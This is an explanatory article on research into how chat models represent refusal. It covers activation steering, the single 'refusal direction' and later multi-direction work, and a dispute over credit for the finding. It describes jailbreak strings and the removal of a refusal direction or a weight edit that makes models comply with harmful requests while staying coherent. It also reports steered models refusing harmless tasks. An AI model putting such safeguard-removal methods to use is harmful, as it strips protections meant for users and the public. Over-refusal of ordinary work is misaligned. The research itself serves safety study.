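The test used 500 new instructions, half of them harmful. The first figure in the table is the share of harmless instructions that Vicuna followed, and the second is the share of harmful ones it refused.

| | No jailbreak | "Sure here's" | Nonsense string |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 94% / 99% | 98% / 65% | 98% / 16% |
| Adding the vector | 86% / 99% | 95% / 78% | 92% / 81% |
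| Piece-wise operation | 88% / 99% | 96% / 84% | 92% / 83% |

Against the nonsense string, the piece-wise operation raised refusals of harmful instructions from 16% to 83%. Zou's group wrote that the model kept its ability to follow benign instructions, which slightly overstates the result. The share of harmless instructions it followed without a jailbreak fell from 94% to 88%, or about 15 more failures in 250. The piece-wise version was only a little better than adding the vector.

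### Why detecting harm is different from refusing

Refusal is something a model does, while a researcher has to infer from its activations whether it has detected harm. On ordinary prompts, refusal and harm detection almost always occur together, so a vector that represented only the upcoming refusal would have classified the instructions given to Vicuna as harmful or harmless almost perfectly.

Jailbreaks separate harm from refusal. With the nonsense string, Vicuna refused 16% of harmful instructions and followed 98% of harmless ones, so a detector that tracked only refusal would have been right about 57% of the time. The vector was right more than 90% of the time, so it must have contained information about harm that did not depend on whether the model refused.

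It could still have contained information about refusal too. Suppose a model keeps two numbers, one for harm and one for refusal:

- An ordinary harmful instruction has the activation (6, 4), and the model refuses it.
- A harmless instruction has (0, 0).
- A jailbroken harmful instruction has (6, 0), because the jailbreak has wiped out the refusal number.

The difference between the ordinary harmful and harmless instructions is (6, 4). The projection onto this vector is about 7.2 for the ordinary harmful instruction, 5.0 for the jailbroken one and 0 for the harmless one. A cut-off halfway between 0 and 7.2 still classifies the jailbroken instruction as harmful. Adding (6, 4) to the jailbroken activation gives (12, 4), which restores the refusal number, so the model refuses again. A mixed vector would therefore produce both of the section's main results.

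The way Zou's group took the reading makes a mixture more likely. For most concepts, they used a template that asked the model about the concept. Here they used the ordinary chat format without asking about harm, and by default they took the reading at the last token, just before Vicuna starts its reply, when it may already be representing whether to refuse. The section shows that the vector detects harm and that adding it increases refusal. It doesn't show that refusal depends on the vector alone, and it has no experiment in which removing the vector stops the model from refusing.

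Another result in the paper suggests that refusal depends on more than harmfulness. Zou's group made vectors for emotions from scenarios about them, then tested Llama 2 Chat on 500 harmful instructions. The model complied with none of them normally or when they added the sadness vector, but with all of them when they added the happiness vector. They linked this to research showing that people are more compliant in a good mood.

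### Activation engineering, activation steering and representation engineering

The abstract of the ActAdd paper defines activation engineering as "the inference-time modification of activations" to control a model's output, meaning modification while the model is running rather than during training. Later in the paper, Turner and colleagues define it more narrowly, as creating vectors that change the output when added to a model whose weights stay fixed. They still count switching off attention heads as activation engineering, though it fits the broader definition better.

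Representation engineering is even broader than activation engineering. Zou and colleagues define it as a top-down approach to transparency that takes representations as its basic unit and aims both to understand and to control them. Their definition includes using a vector as a lie detector, even if the model's output never changes, and LoRRA, which changes the weights. Neither is activation engineering in Turner's sense, but ActAdd fits both definitions. Zou's group wrote that they "identify and characterize" an emerging area, so they were claiming to have named and organised it. Some of the work in that area was older than their paper.

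*Representation Engineering* does not define activation steering. The phrase appears there only in the titles of two of Rimsky's forum posts, and Zou's group call the methods of Turner and Li "activation editing". In ordinary use, activation steering means something close to Turner's narrower definition, and the term has the advantage of describing what the researcher does.

Later definitions of representation engineering kept both halves. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes finding representations by giving the network contrasting pairs of inputs, then modifying those representations to steer the network. Contrasting pairs have become part of how the field is described, although Zou's group had treated their use as one baseline method.

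The choice of name can also affect who gets credit. vgel.me's blog post *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip* explains the method to programmers. It introduces the method through Zou's paper, calls the vector a "control vector", and mentions the GPT-2 work in brackets as "some similar work published in May 2023".

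## What did the refusal post show, and has the finding held up?

Zou's group had shown that adding a harmfulness vector makes a chat model refuse more often, but they had not tested whether a model can still refuse without it. Arditi, Obeso and their co-authors ran that test in April 2024. They had begun by searching the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat for the "refusal circuit", the particular attention heads and neurons that turn a harmful instruction into a refusal. One of their tools was activation patching, which copies a component's activation from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. According to *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, these tools gave them the rough outline of a circuit but little insight. So they turned to studying what the residual stream contains, regardless of which component put it there.

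They offered an explanation in a footnote. Research at the time suggested that fine-tuning mostly refines circuits a model already has, or nudges its activations towards certain regions, and they assumed that models learn to refuse only in fine-tuning. That assumption has not held up well. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* cites later work which found that base models often refuse before any fine-tuning.

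### Finding the direction and turning it up

The group hypothesized that many kinds of harmful instruction switch on one feature in the middle of the model, and that the model then writes in a "should refuse" mode. If so, removing the feature should stop the model from refusing, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests. To find the feature, they ran each model on equal numbers of harmful and harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the last token. The harmful instructions came from three safety-testing datasets, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. They then took the difference between the harmful and harmless means at every layer and kept the direction that worked best on a separate validation set.

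The last token is a sensible place to look because attention can draw on the whole instruction there, and the model is about to choose the first word of its reply. For some models, a slightly earlier token worked better.

Removing the direction suppressed refusal in models from several families. To test the other prediction, the group raised the direction in harmless prompts to its average level on harmful ones. If $h_1, \dots, h_n$ are the activations of the harmful prompts at the chosen layer and $r$ is the direction, the average level is

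$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i \cdot r$

and the new activation is

$x' = x + (\bar{p} - x \cdot r)\,r$

The term in brackets is the difference between the prompt's projection and the harmful average. In the toy example, the harmful average is 7.8 and the new harmless instruction (2, 1) has a projection of 2.0. The formula adds 5.8 × (0.6, 0.8) and gives about (5.5, 5.6), whose projection is 7.8. An instruction with a projection of 3.6 would also end at 7.8.

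The group tried this on 128 harmless instructions from Alpaca, changing one layer at every token position. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". The models now refused harmless requests. Google's Gemma 7B declined to list five books about machine learning, saying that would be "unethical and potentially harmful".

Arditi's group called this result unsurprising, since Zou's group had already seen refusals of harmless instructions rise by 8 percentage points in Vicuna-13B. It was still a fair test of the hypothesis. Arditi's group had chosen each model's direction only by the effect of removing it, not by how well it induced refusal, so the second prediction could easily have failed.

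The post's evidence from PCA is weaker. The researchers ran PCA on harmful and harmless activations together and found that the first component alone separated the two groups and, after a certain layer, matched the difference in means. They took this as strong evidence that refusal is one-dimensional, but PCA tends to give this result for any two groups that lie far apart. For example, if two equally large groups have a variance of 1 in every direction and their averages are 6 apart, the combined variance is $1 + 6^2/4 = 10$ along the line between the averages and still 1 in every perpendicular direction. The first component follows that line whatever distinguishes the groups, and requests from a safety test differ from Alpaca's instructions in topic and wording as well as in harm.

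### What changed in the paper

The post covered models from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues kept that range in the paper and listed 13 models from five families: Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Some had learned to refuse through ordinary fine-tuning, and others through preference optimization, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse replies.

| | Forum post | Paper |
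|---|---|---|
| Where candidate directions come from | Every layer, usually at the last token | Every layer, at every template token after the instruction |
| How the group chose one | Effect on refusal when removed | Also its effect when added, and how little else it changed |
| How they induced refusal | Set the projection to the harmful average | Added the whole difference-in-means vector |
| Harmless test instructions | 128 | 100 |
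| Tests of general ability | None reported | Knowledge, science, arithmetic, truthfulness and others |

The two ways of inducing refusal give the same average projection. In the toy example, adding the vector (3, 4) raises every projection by 5, so the harmless instructions move from 1.4, 3.4 and 3.6 to 6.4, 8.4 and 8.6. Their average is 7.8, the level that the post's formula gives to each of them, but the paper's version preserves the differences between instructions. The group's new way of choosing a direction has a slight drawback. Because they now selected for the ability to induce refusal, success at inducing it is a less independent check than it was in the post.

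The tests of general ability matter because a model could stop refusing by becoming worse at everything. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the largest Llama 3 model scored 79.9% with the direction and 79.8% without it. Its scores on school science questions and arithmetic problems also fell by less than half a point. Of the 13 models, only Qwen 7B and Yi 34B had a score on any of these tests that fell outside the 99% confidence interval of the original model's score.

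TruthfulQA was the exception, with accuracy falling consistently, by between 1.0 and 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. Arditi and colleagues noted that its questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss. That explanation is plausible, and it also means that the direction affects more than whether a model refuses.

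Removing the direction had a much weaker effect on the Llama 2 models when they ran with their default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines, than when they ran without it. The Qwen models showed no comparable gap. Further analysis suggested that the wording of the prompts did not fully explain the difference.

The paper also returned to the project's original question. Arditi and colleagues tested Qwen 1.8B on 128 harmful instructions that it refused, running each one unchanged, with a nonsense string that works as a jailbreak, and with a random string of the same length. The activations stayed closely aligned with the refusal direction when the string was random, but the jailbreak string reduced the alignment to about the level of harmless instructions. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction normally attend to the instruction, but with the jailbreak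 string they attended mostly to the string.

This seems to contradict the finding by Zou's group that a harmfulness vector still classified more than 90% of instructions correctly under the same kind of jailbreak. Arditi and colleagues noted the contrast but did not resolve it. They also warned that this analysis covered only one model and one string.

Arditi and colleagues listed more limitations in the NeurIPS 2024 version of the paper than in the post. In the post, they wrote that they did not fully understand how the model computes the direction from the input or turns it into a refusal, that a better method might find a cleaner direction, and that larger or differently trained models might behave differently. In the paper, they added that every measure of a chat model's coherence is flawed in some way and that they had not tested proprietary models. They described the work as "more of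 an existence proof" than a careful study of how to extract the direction.

### Other directions control refusal too

The results support the modest claim that each of these models has at least one direction that controls whether it refuses harmful requests. The title can also suggest that this is the only such direction and that every kind of refusal depends on it. Later work has mostly confirmed the modest claim and refuted the stronger one. The main experiments in that work used open models with at most 14 billion parameters, so Arditi's group still has the best evidence for models of around 70 billion.

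In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, an ICML paper, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions with gradient descent instead of computing them from averages. They wanted vectors that raised refusal when added and lowered it when removed, with little effect on replies to harmless instructions. They found many such vectors, which form what they call a "concept cone". A cone is the set of directions made by combining a few basis vectors in non-negative amounts. With the basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane between them.

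The group found refusal cones with up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. The weakest of these directions became less effective as the cone's dimension rose, and this happened faster in small models than in large ones, likely because larger models have larger activation spaces. Activations have 5,120 entries in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

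Basis vectors at right angles might still belong to one mechanism. Suppose an activation is (4, 2), each number corresponds to one refusal direction, and the next layer adds half of the first number to the second. The second number becomes 4. If a researcher removes the first direction before that layer, the activation is (0, 2) and the second number stays at 2, half of what it would have been. Wollschläger's group observed this kind of interference in real models, so they set a stricter test. Two directions are "representationally independent" if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer.

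They found several directions that nearly passed this test and affected refusal far more than random vectors did, though each additional one had a smaller effect. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together had more effect than removing one, which suggests that they do not all act through the same mechanism. But it took four of them to have more effect than the ordinary difference in means, so the original direction seems to be the most important one.

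Turner's group had warned that a search can find vectors the model never uses. Wollschläger and colleagues partly answered this by finding text that weakens one of their independent directions, which shows that input text can at least affect it. They also acknowledged that they may have missed fully distinct mechanisms because they optimized every direction towards the same target replies. They had generated those replies with the difference-in-means direction.

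The post guessed that a cleaner direction might exist, and their method found one. Gemma 2 9B normally scored 61.1 on TruthfulQA, compared with 52.8 after the difference-in-means direction was removed and 56.7 after the optimized one was removed. Across seven models, the drop in score was 40% smaller on average with the optimized direction.

In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how the activations of Llama 3 8B shift when the model learns to refuse jailbreaks. They found that one dominant direction governed refusal. Smaller directions at right angles to it corresponded to features such as role-playing and hypothetical stories, and could strengthen or weaken the dominant one. This matches the result for Gemma 2 2B fairly well.

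Piras, Mura and colleagues (2026), in *SOM Directions Are Better than One*, thought it was a mistake to look for directions at right angles. They used a self-organizing map, a grid of points that an algorithm fits to data until each point is in the middle of the data around it. They fitted a four-by-four grid to the activations of 4,000 harmful prompts and subtracted the average activation for 6,000 harmless prompts from every point, which gave 16 candidate directions per model. With a single point instead of a grid, the method gives almost exactly the difference in means.

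Piras and colleagues found that a combination of two to seven directions controlled refusal better than one in all eight models they tested. Many of the directions were moderately or strongly aligned with each other and with the difference in means, but not identical. They concluded that refusal occupies a curved region of activation space and that a single direction captures only part of it. Their experiment cannot quite establish this, because a search over hundreds of combinations has more chances to find something effective than a single average does. They also could not reproduce the figure that Arditi's group had reported for the smallest Llama 2 model, on which the single direction had no effect in their set-up.

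The most direct test of how many directions are needed is also the most recent. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, defined $S(k)$ as the share of replies that change as intended and stay coherent when a researcher steers with $k$ directions. A behaviour is "$t$-dim steerable" if

$S(k+1) \ge S(k)$ for $k < t$, and $S(k) \approx S(t)$ for $k \ge t$

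More directions help until there are $t$ of them, and after that they add almost nothing. The group tried one, two, three and five directions on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. One direction was enough both to induce and to suppress refusals of harmful requests. PCA and two other methods gave different directions that worked about equally well.

These results are easier to reconcile with those of Piras and colleagues for some models than for others. Both groups tested Qwen 2.5 3B, where Piras's combinations were only slightly better than one direction. On Llama 3 8B the combinations were far better, although Wang and colleagues found one direction sufficient for the closely related Llama 3.1. Wang and colleagues also counted any coherent reply that was not a refusal as a success, while Piras and colleagues required the model to carry out the request. A single direction could be enough to meet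 the easier standard but not the harder one.

### Harmfulness and refusal come apart

Arditi's group had acknowledged that their direction might represent harm instead of refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in three chat models in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's message to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. Without these tokens, the refusal rate for harmful instructions fell from 100% to 85% in Llama 2 7B, from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 8B and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2 7B. Some of the decision to refuse therefore seems to form while the model processes the added tokens.

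Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the user's last token with activations at the final token of the whole input. The informative cases were the models' mistakes, where a model accepted a harmful instruction or refused a harmless one. Activations for accepted harmful instructions resembled those for other harmful instructions at the user's last token, but those for other accepted instructions at the final token. Similarly, refused harmless instructions resembled other harmless instructions at the user's last token and other refused ones at the final token.

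The group then took a difference in means at each position, which gave a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless instructions, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

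Both directions can cause refusals, so Zhao and colleagues needed another way to tell them apart. After each instruction, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. "No" is the correct answer for a harmless instruction, and it is also a typical start to a refusal. When they added the harmfulness direction to harmless instructions, the answer began to change to "Certainly", but when they added the refusal direction, it generally stayed "No". Subtracting the harmfulness direction from harmful instructions made the model answer "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not.

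This is good evidence that the direction Arditi's group found, which they also took from the end of the input, is correctly called a refusal direction. It also helps explain the disagreement over jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues found that nonsense strings and jailbreak templates reduced the refusal signal, while the harmfulness signal often remained. Arditi's group may have measured the refusal signal and Zou's group the harmfulness signal. This explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because Zou's group by default took their reading at the last token, where Zhao and colleagues found mostly the refusal signal.

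The separation is also less clean than the paper's title suggests. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness signal and tested it on harmful instructions that the models had accepted. It flagged 94% of them in Llama 2 but only 59% in Llama 3 and 55% in Qwen2. Llama 3 and Qwen2 could have accepted a large share of these instructions because they didn't represent them as harmful.

### Refusals that have nothing to do with harm

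Chat models also refuse harmless requests that are impossible, unclear or based on a mistake about what a model is. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* covers eleven categories, including hate speech, help with crime, unqualified professional advice, incomplete questions, tasks beyond a model's abilities and requests that treat it as a person. For each category, the researchers computed the difference in mean activations between 32 prompts that called for refusal and 32 benign ones, in versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

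In Gemma, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other, and a few pairs were almost at right angles. The categories about safety and acceptable content formed one cluster, and those about ability or missing information formed another. By this measure, there is no single refusal direction.

The directions were much more alike in their effects. The researchers built a test of 200 prompts, half of which called for refusal, and chose them so that each unsteered model would refuse exactly 50% of each half. For six of the directions, the table gives the share of prompts calling for refusal that the steered model refused, followed by the share of benign prompts it refused.

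| Direction from | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 100% / 100% | 99% / 100% | 94% / 97% |
| Hate speech | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 97% / 100% |
| Treating the model as a person | 100% / 97% | 88% / 85% | 96% / 100% |
| Tasks beyond its abilities | 98% / 97% | 92% / 90% | 97% / 100% |
| Unanswerable questions | 96% / 93% | 97% / 93% | 97% / 90% |
| Incomplete questions | 92% / 94% | 65% / 70% | 50% / 47% |

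Both figures rise together in almost every case, so steering makes the model refuse more without making it better at choosing what to refuse. The researchers call this a "shared one-dimensional control knob". The table makes the evidence for this idea look a little stronger than it is, because most of the figures are near 100%, where any two directions that work at all look the same. But the paper reports the same trade-off at lower strengths. The direction from incomplete questions is an exception, since it had no noticeable effect on Qwen.

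The way the model refused did change with the direction. Directions derived from requests that treat the model as a person produced replies about not being human, and directions derived from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion.

A shared component would explain how different directions can have the same effect. If each direction combines a common part with a part of its own at right angles to it, a cosine similarity of 0.5, typical for these categories, means that the two parts are equally long, each about 0.71 of the direction's length. Steering strongly along any of the directions then gives the model a large push in the common direction, and the remainder can affect the wording. The researchers found something similar with a sparse autoencoder. A small core of features recurred across the categories, while many others appeared in only one or a few.

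Removing directions gave less consistent results. Without the safety direction, refusals on safety grounds fell sharply, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the other categories. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven categories had a much broader effect, which supports the idea of a common part. In a separate pooled test, however, the general safety direction had almost no effect on Gemma, which is hard to reconcile with the other result or with the findings of Arditi's group. The choice of layer may be one reason, because the researchers picked the layer for removal by a systematic search in Llama and Qwen but do not report such a search for Gemma.

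Some of the differences between categories may come from the prompts, since questions about hate speech and questions with missing details have little in common besides the refusal. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) controlled for this with 213 matched sets of four prompts. A set might ask how to find someone's phone number. In one prompt the person does not exist, so the model should say that it doesn't know, and in another the person is real and the request invades their privacy. The other two prompts are near-copies that the model should answer.

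The group kept only sets on which all six of its models behaved as intended. The models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and a version of each that the group had trained further on both kinds of refusal. The directions for "I don't know" and "I shouldn't" had cosine similarities between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. That is well above the typical figure for the eleven categories, which suggests that differences in topic and wording accounted for part of the gap.

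Son and colleagues also reported that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction's length lay along the line midway between the two. This follows from the cosine similarities, so it adds no further evidence. When two directions have cosine similarity $c$, the fraction of each one's length along the midway line is $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$, which is 0.92 for $c = 0.70$ and 0.95 for $c = 0.79$.

Their other test did suggest that the two kinds of refusal are not interchangeable, because the probes transferred better in one direction than the other. A probe trained on safety refusals classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge cases correctly, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58% to 63% of the safety cases correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues concluded that a model first commits to refusing and then, in later layers, represents the reason.

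Wang and colleagues told a model to refuse every request, then asked it something harmless, such as the difference between nuclear fission and fusion. The direction for safety refusals did not fully control these refusals. The group also computed new directions from examples of general refusal, but even five at once did not fully control them, and in Qwen, removing three or more began to make the replies incoherent.

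They concluded that refusal in general contexts has a richer structure than refusal on safety grounds, but the difference may come from how they found the directions. They recorded activations for safety refusals at the end of the prompt, just before the model replied, but for general refusals at the end of a finished reply. A finished refusal differs from a finished answer in length, wording and subject matter, so the five directions may have captured those differences rather than the decision to refuse. Taking both sets of directions from the end of the prompt would help to distinguish these explanations.

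## How was credit for the refusal result disputed and settled?

The dispute over credit for the refusal result began as soon as Arditi's group published the post on 27 April 2024 and was largely over by 30 April, long before the follow-up studies came out. The post had a section headed "Citing this work" but none on related work. According to Dan H, the earlier research it mentioned was mostly about removing safeguards by fine-tuning and about directions for truth. It did not cite *Representation Engineering*, in which Zou and colleagues had made the chat model Vicuna-13B refuse more often by adding a harmfulness vector.

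### The first comment and the sentence someone added to it

Dan H, that paper's last author, posted a comment that opened with "From Andy Zou", the name of the paper's first author. Zou wrote that Section 6.2 of their paper "shows exactly this". He linked to a demo in the paper's code repository, where adding a "harmlessness" direction made a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. He also pointed out that their piece-wise operation made a model more robust to jailbreaks without making it refuse many more harmless requests.

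The comment now ends with "This should be cited," but someone added that sentence after Arditi replied, without marking the change. The original comment claimed only that the result was already published, and Arditi answered that claim. With the added sentence, his reply reads like a long refusal of a simple request. On 30 April he added a note explaining this, and said that the request for a citation was "highly reasonable" and that his group was at fault for omitting the citation.

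Another researcher called the edit bad faith because it made an accusation of duplicate work look like a request for a citation. The motive is hard to know. Zou's next message openly asked for a citation, so he and Dan H were not hiding what they wanted, but the unmarked edit still misled later readers.

### What Arditi conceded and what he defended

Arditi said that his group had drawn inspiration from Zou's paper and other work on steering, but had read Section 6.2 carefully before writing and concluded that their finding was different. He accepted that inducing refusal with established techniques was not new, and said it was quite easy. He claimed that the new result was an intervention that consistently stopped models from refusing and kept them coherent. Section 6.2 has no experiment of that kind and covers only one model.

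He also argued that the vector in Section 6.2 represents whether an instruction is harmful, not whether the model will refuse, because it still classified instructions correctly when a jailbreak had stopped Vicuna from refusing. But Arditi's group had also found its direction by comparing harmful and harmless instructions and did not claim to know what that direction represented, so in April 2024 nobody could say that one group had found harmfulness and the other refusal.

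Arditi had not known about the demo and had not thought to search the code repository for a result the paper did not report. He noted that the demo showed one prompt on one model. His group had tried something similar, subtracting the refusal direction at particular layers, but could not consistently bypass refusal without making the model incoherent. He called this evidence anecdotal and said he would be interested in a comparison of how the two methods affect refusal and coherence.

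### Is removing a direction just adding it with a minus sign?

Zou replied, again through Dan H's account, that bypassing refusal is "merely adding a negative sign" to the direction used to strengthen it. He thought either experiment showed that a single direction can mediate refusal, as the post's title claimed. He also said that projecting a direction out of an activation is a special case of adding a multiple of that direction.

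The algebra is right. Both operations have the form

$x' = x + c\,r$

where $x$ is the activation and $r$ is the direction. For ordinary steering, the researcher picks one value of $c$ and uses it everywhere. For ablation, $c = -(x \cdot r)$, so it is different for every activation. Arditi explained in another comment why this matters. Most harmless prompts have a projection of about zero on the refusal direction, while harmful prompts have a strongly positive one. That observation was what led his group to try ablation.

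The toy instructions from earlier show the difference. The harmless ones have an average projection of 2.8, so measuring from 2.8 centers them around zero, as in the real models. The harmful ones then average 5.

| | Unchanged | After subtracting 5 | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless instructions | −1.4, 0.6, 0.8 | −6.4, −4.4, −4.2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Harmful instructions | 3.6, 4.8, 6.6 | −1.4, −0.2, 1.6 | 0, 0, 0 |

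Subtraction brings the harmful instructions down to roughly the harmless level, but it also pushes the harmless ones to values the model never normally produces. A larger coefficient would lower the most harmful instruction, which is still at 1.6, but push everything else further out. Ablation barely moves the harmless instructions and has no coefficient to tune. Zou's group had themselves listed this as a drawback of adding a fixed vector, so the choice of coefficient mattered.

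The argument about the minus sign also has a logical gap. Even if activating part of a model is sufficient to cause refusal, disabling that part may not prevent it, because something else in the model may also cause refusal. Arditi had run into this problem in earlier work on Llama 2 7B, where he and his collaborators could induce refusal by changing the outputs of just six attention heads at one token position. When they switched those heads off on a harmful prompt, or replaced their outputs with those from a harmless one, the model still refused strongly.

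The same early work also partly supports Zou. Arditi's group had extracted an average "refusal signal" from the six heads and bypassed refusal by subtracting it. So subtraction could work, at least in that model, and by April 2024 both sides already knew the idea of turning refusal off with a vector.

Zou was right about the algebra, and right that his group had publicly demonstrated a bypass before the post. He was wrong that Section 6.2 showed "exactly this", because strengthening refusal does not establish that a model needs the direction to refuse. Arditi was right on that point, and right that a single prompt is weak evidence.

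His claim about coherence was less secure than he made it sound. The post had examples of coherent answers and a safety score that would expose some kinds of gibberish, but no measurements of general ability. A commenter said that a few examples were not enough, because it is easy to fool oneself without numbers, and doubted that Dan H's paper had such measurements either. The commenter then measured the perplexity of Llama 3 8B on Wikipedia text and got 9.75 for the original model and 9.22 for the modified one. The modified model seemed slightly better, but the commenter had stored the original at lower precision. Another reader said that Llama 3 8B is unusually sensitive to lower precision, which makes the comparison nearly useless. Arditi agreed that the question needed proper tests, and his group ran them for the paper.

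### Rimsky's list of what was new

Nina Rimsky, who led the CAA paper, had published a forum post on bypassing refusal with activation steering. She believed it was the earliest work on changing refusal in a chat model by adding vectors to the residual stream, but admitted that her version damaged coherence too much to be useful. She thought the new post went beyond both her own work and Zou's, and gave six reasons. Dan H called her account inaccurate and responded to each reason.

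| What Rimsky thought was new | Dan H's answer | Who had the better case |
|---|---|---|
| Removing refusal almost completely, with much less damage to coherence | Zou's paper and demo showed coherent models | Rimsky, although the post had not measured coherence |
| A thorough study of projection | They had tried it and found no substantial benefit for jailbreaking | Mixed: the operation is in Zou's paper, but Section 6.2 has no results for it |
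| Finding that harmful and harmless instructions make the best vector | They used such instructions too | Dan H |
| Removing the direction at every layer | They also worked on several layers | Rimsky, for refusal |
| Testing many models | Vicuna in the paper, Llama 2 in the demo, and other models for other concepts | Rimsky |
| Turning the method into an edit of the weights | They edited weights too | Rimsky |

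Dan H's strongest answer was about the instructions, since Section 6.2 also compared harmful instructions with ordinary ones. Rimsky had said the post found this kind of pairing the most effective, but Arditi's group reported no comparison with other kinds. Dan H's answer on the number of models did not address how many his group had stopped from refusing, and he could name only the one in the demo.

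Dan H said that weight editing was the reason for the name "representation engineering". Rimsky checked the paper again and could not find the type of edit used in the post. Zou's group edited weights with LoRRA, which needs training. Arditi's group changed them by a direct calculation, so that no part of the model could write along the refusal direction, and the edited model behaved just as the original did under ablation. Arditi claimed less for this step than Rimsky did. He called it a "nice trick", said it was not a big leap from ablation, and was not sure it was new.

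The closest precedent for ablation at every layer was "concept scrubbing", which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, rather than anything in Zou's or Rimsky's work. It erases a concept from a model at every layer, and they had used it on grammatical categories and gender. Arditi pointed a commenter to this work and described its "concept erasure" as similar to his group's ablation. One of its authors joined the thread to ask whether the group had tried their erasure method, LEACE, which should disturb the activations less. Arditi said they had not, and that it might well be more precise, though his group's method was simpler. The work overlapped with Arditi's about as much as Zou's did, but this exchange involved no accusations.

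Rimsky's last argument was that details matter more for refusal than Dan H allowed. She had spent time on the problem and found it easy to make a model refuse less, or refuse far too much, but hard to remove refusal fully without the right vector and technique. She knew the subject well but was not a neutral judge, because she had supervised the earlier project on refusal by Arditi and his co-author Oscar Obeso, through a mentoring programme called SPAR, and had reviewed the post. She said, correctly, that she was not in the research group.

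### Was leaving out the citation misconduct?

Arditi's remark that his group had read Section 6.2 carefully made the dispute worse. Zou replied that it was "highly unusual" not to mention such similar work anywhere, and that knowingly leaving out the most related experiments generally counts as "plagiarism or citation misconduct". He allowed that norms for blog posts are weaker. According to a later addition to the comment, his paper was more than six months old and in a standard format, so it was prior art, not concurrent work. The addition also stated that Zou had talked to Arditi about the paper months earlier, and that Dan H had talked to Neel Nanda, who supervised the refusal project.

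So Arditi's group knew about the paper. Arditi said he had meant only that they had checked that their findings were different. He wrote that they had always planned a related-work section for their own paper, and he took responsibility for overlooking it in the post. Both statements can be true, but they do not excuse the omission. The group had already compared its result with the nearest earlier experiment, so writing the comparison down would have taken little extra work, and readers needed it.

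Plagiarism was nevertheless the wrong word. The charge would have meant that the group presented Zou's findings as its own, but Zou's paper does not contain the post's main result, that many models stop refusing when the direction is removed. Arditi also overstated his opponents' position. He continued to deny that the work was "exactly the same" as Zou's, in quotation marks, though Zou's phrase was "shows exactly this". The difference is small, but Zou was claiming that his paper contained the result, which could be true even if the post contained other things.

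Readers' votes added to the ill feeling. Zou's second comment fell to −18 "very quickly", and he added a note accusing people of ganging up to bury an embarrassing oversight. Rimsky replied that she had strongly downvoted the comment and was not part of the research group. Dan H said this happened almost every time he brought up academic standards on the forum, and suspected people saw him as an outsider imposing rules.

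The researcher who later criticized the unmarked edit found the whole discussion sad because each side seemed to assume bad faith. This person knew all the post's authors but had not worked on the project. They thought the authors had handled credit poorly at first but put it right when pushed, and that Zou and Dan H deserved an acknowledgement in the post for improving it instead of downvotes. But they rejected the claims of duplication and plagiarism because they considered changing an experiment's set-up and scaling it to larger models valuable original work. They criticized the unmarked edit only after the post's authors had pointed it out.

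### What the two sides agreed on

Arditi's group added a related-work section on 28 April, according to a note in the post. They placed their method in a large body of earlier work that extracts a direction for a concept and uses it to steer a model. They conceded that Section 6.2 of the paper by Zou's group "overlaps significantly" with their own results on inducing refusal, and noted that Zou's group did not report results on bypassing refusal. They wrote that CAA changed refusal in multiple-choice answers but not in open-ended ones.

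The group also seems to have edited the main text, which now credits Zou's group with already increasing refusals of harmless instructions. The original post did not cite the paper by Zou's group, so this credit must have come later, although the dated note covers only the new section.

On 29 April, Arditi apologised in the comments and listed the changes. Besides adding the section, his group had deleted "Citing this work" to make clear that the post was an informal write-up, not an academic work. In the post, the group thanks Rimsky and Daniel Paleka, a researcher at ETH Zürich, for their help, but does not thank Zou or Dan H by name. It attributes the new section only to "a discussion in the comments".

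The quickly written section had at least one mistake. It listed Burns and colleagues (2022) among those who intervene on a model's activations, but their method finds a direction for truth without labels and does not steer with it. Arditi corrected the text after a reader asked about this. The same reader was surprised that the models in Arditi's experiments refused so much more often than the rise of 8 percentage points Zou's group found in Vicuna would suggest. Arditi replied that his group's intervention was strong because it changed every token position, including the tokens the model was generating. Zou's group, by contrast, had been trying to keep Vicuna answering harmless requests, so the two figures come from experiments with opposite aims.

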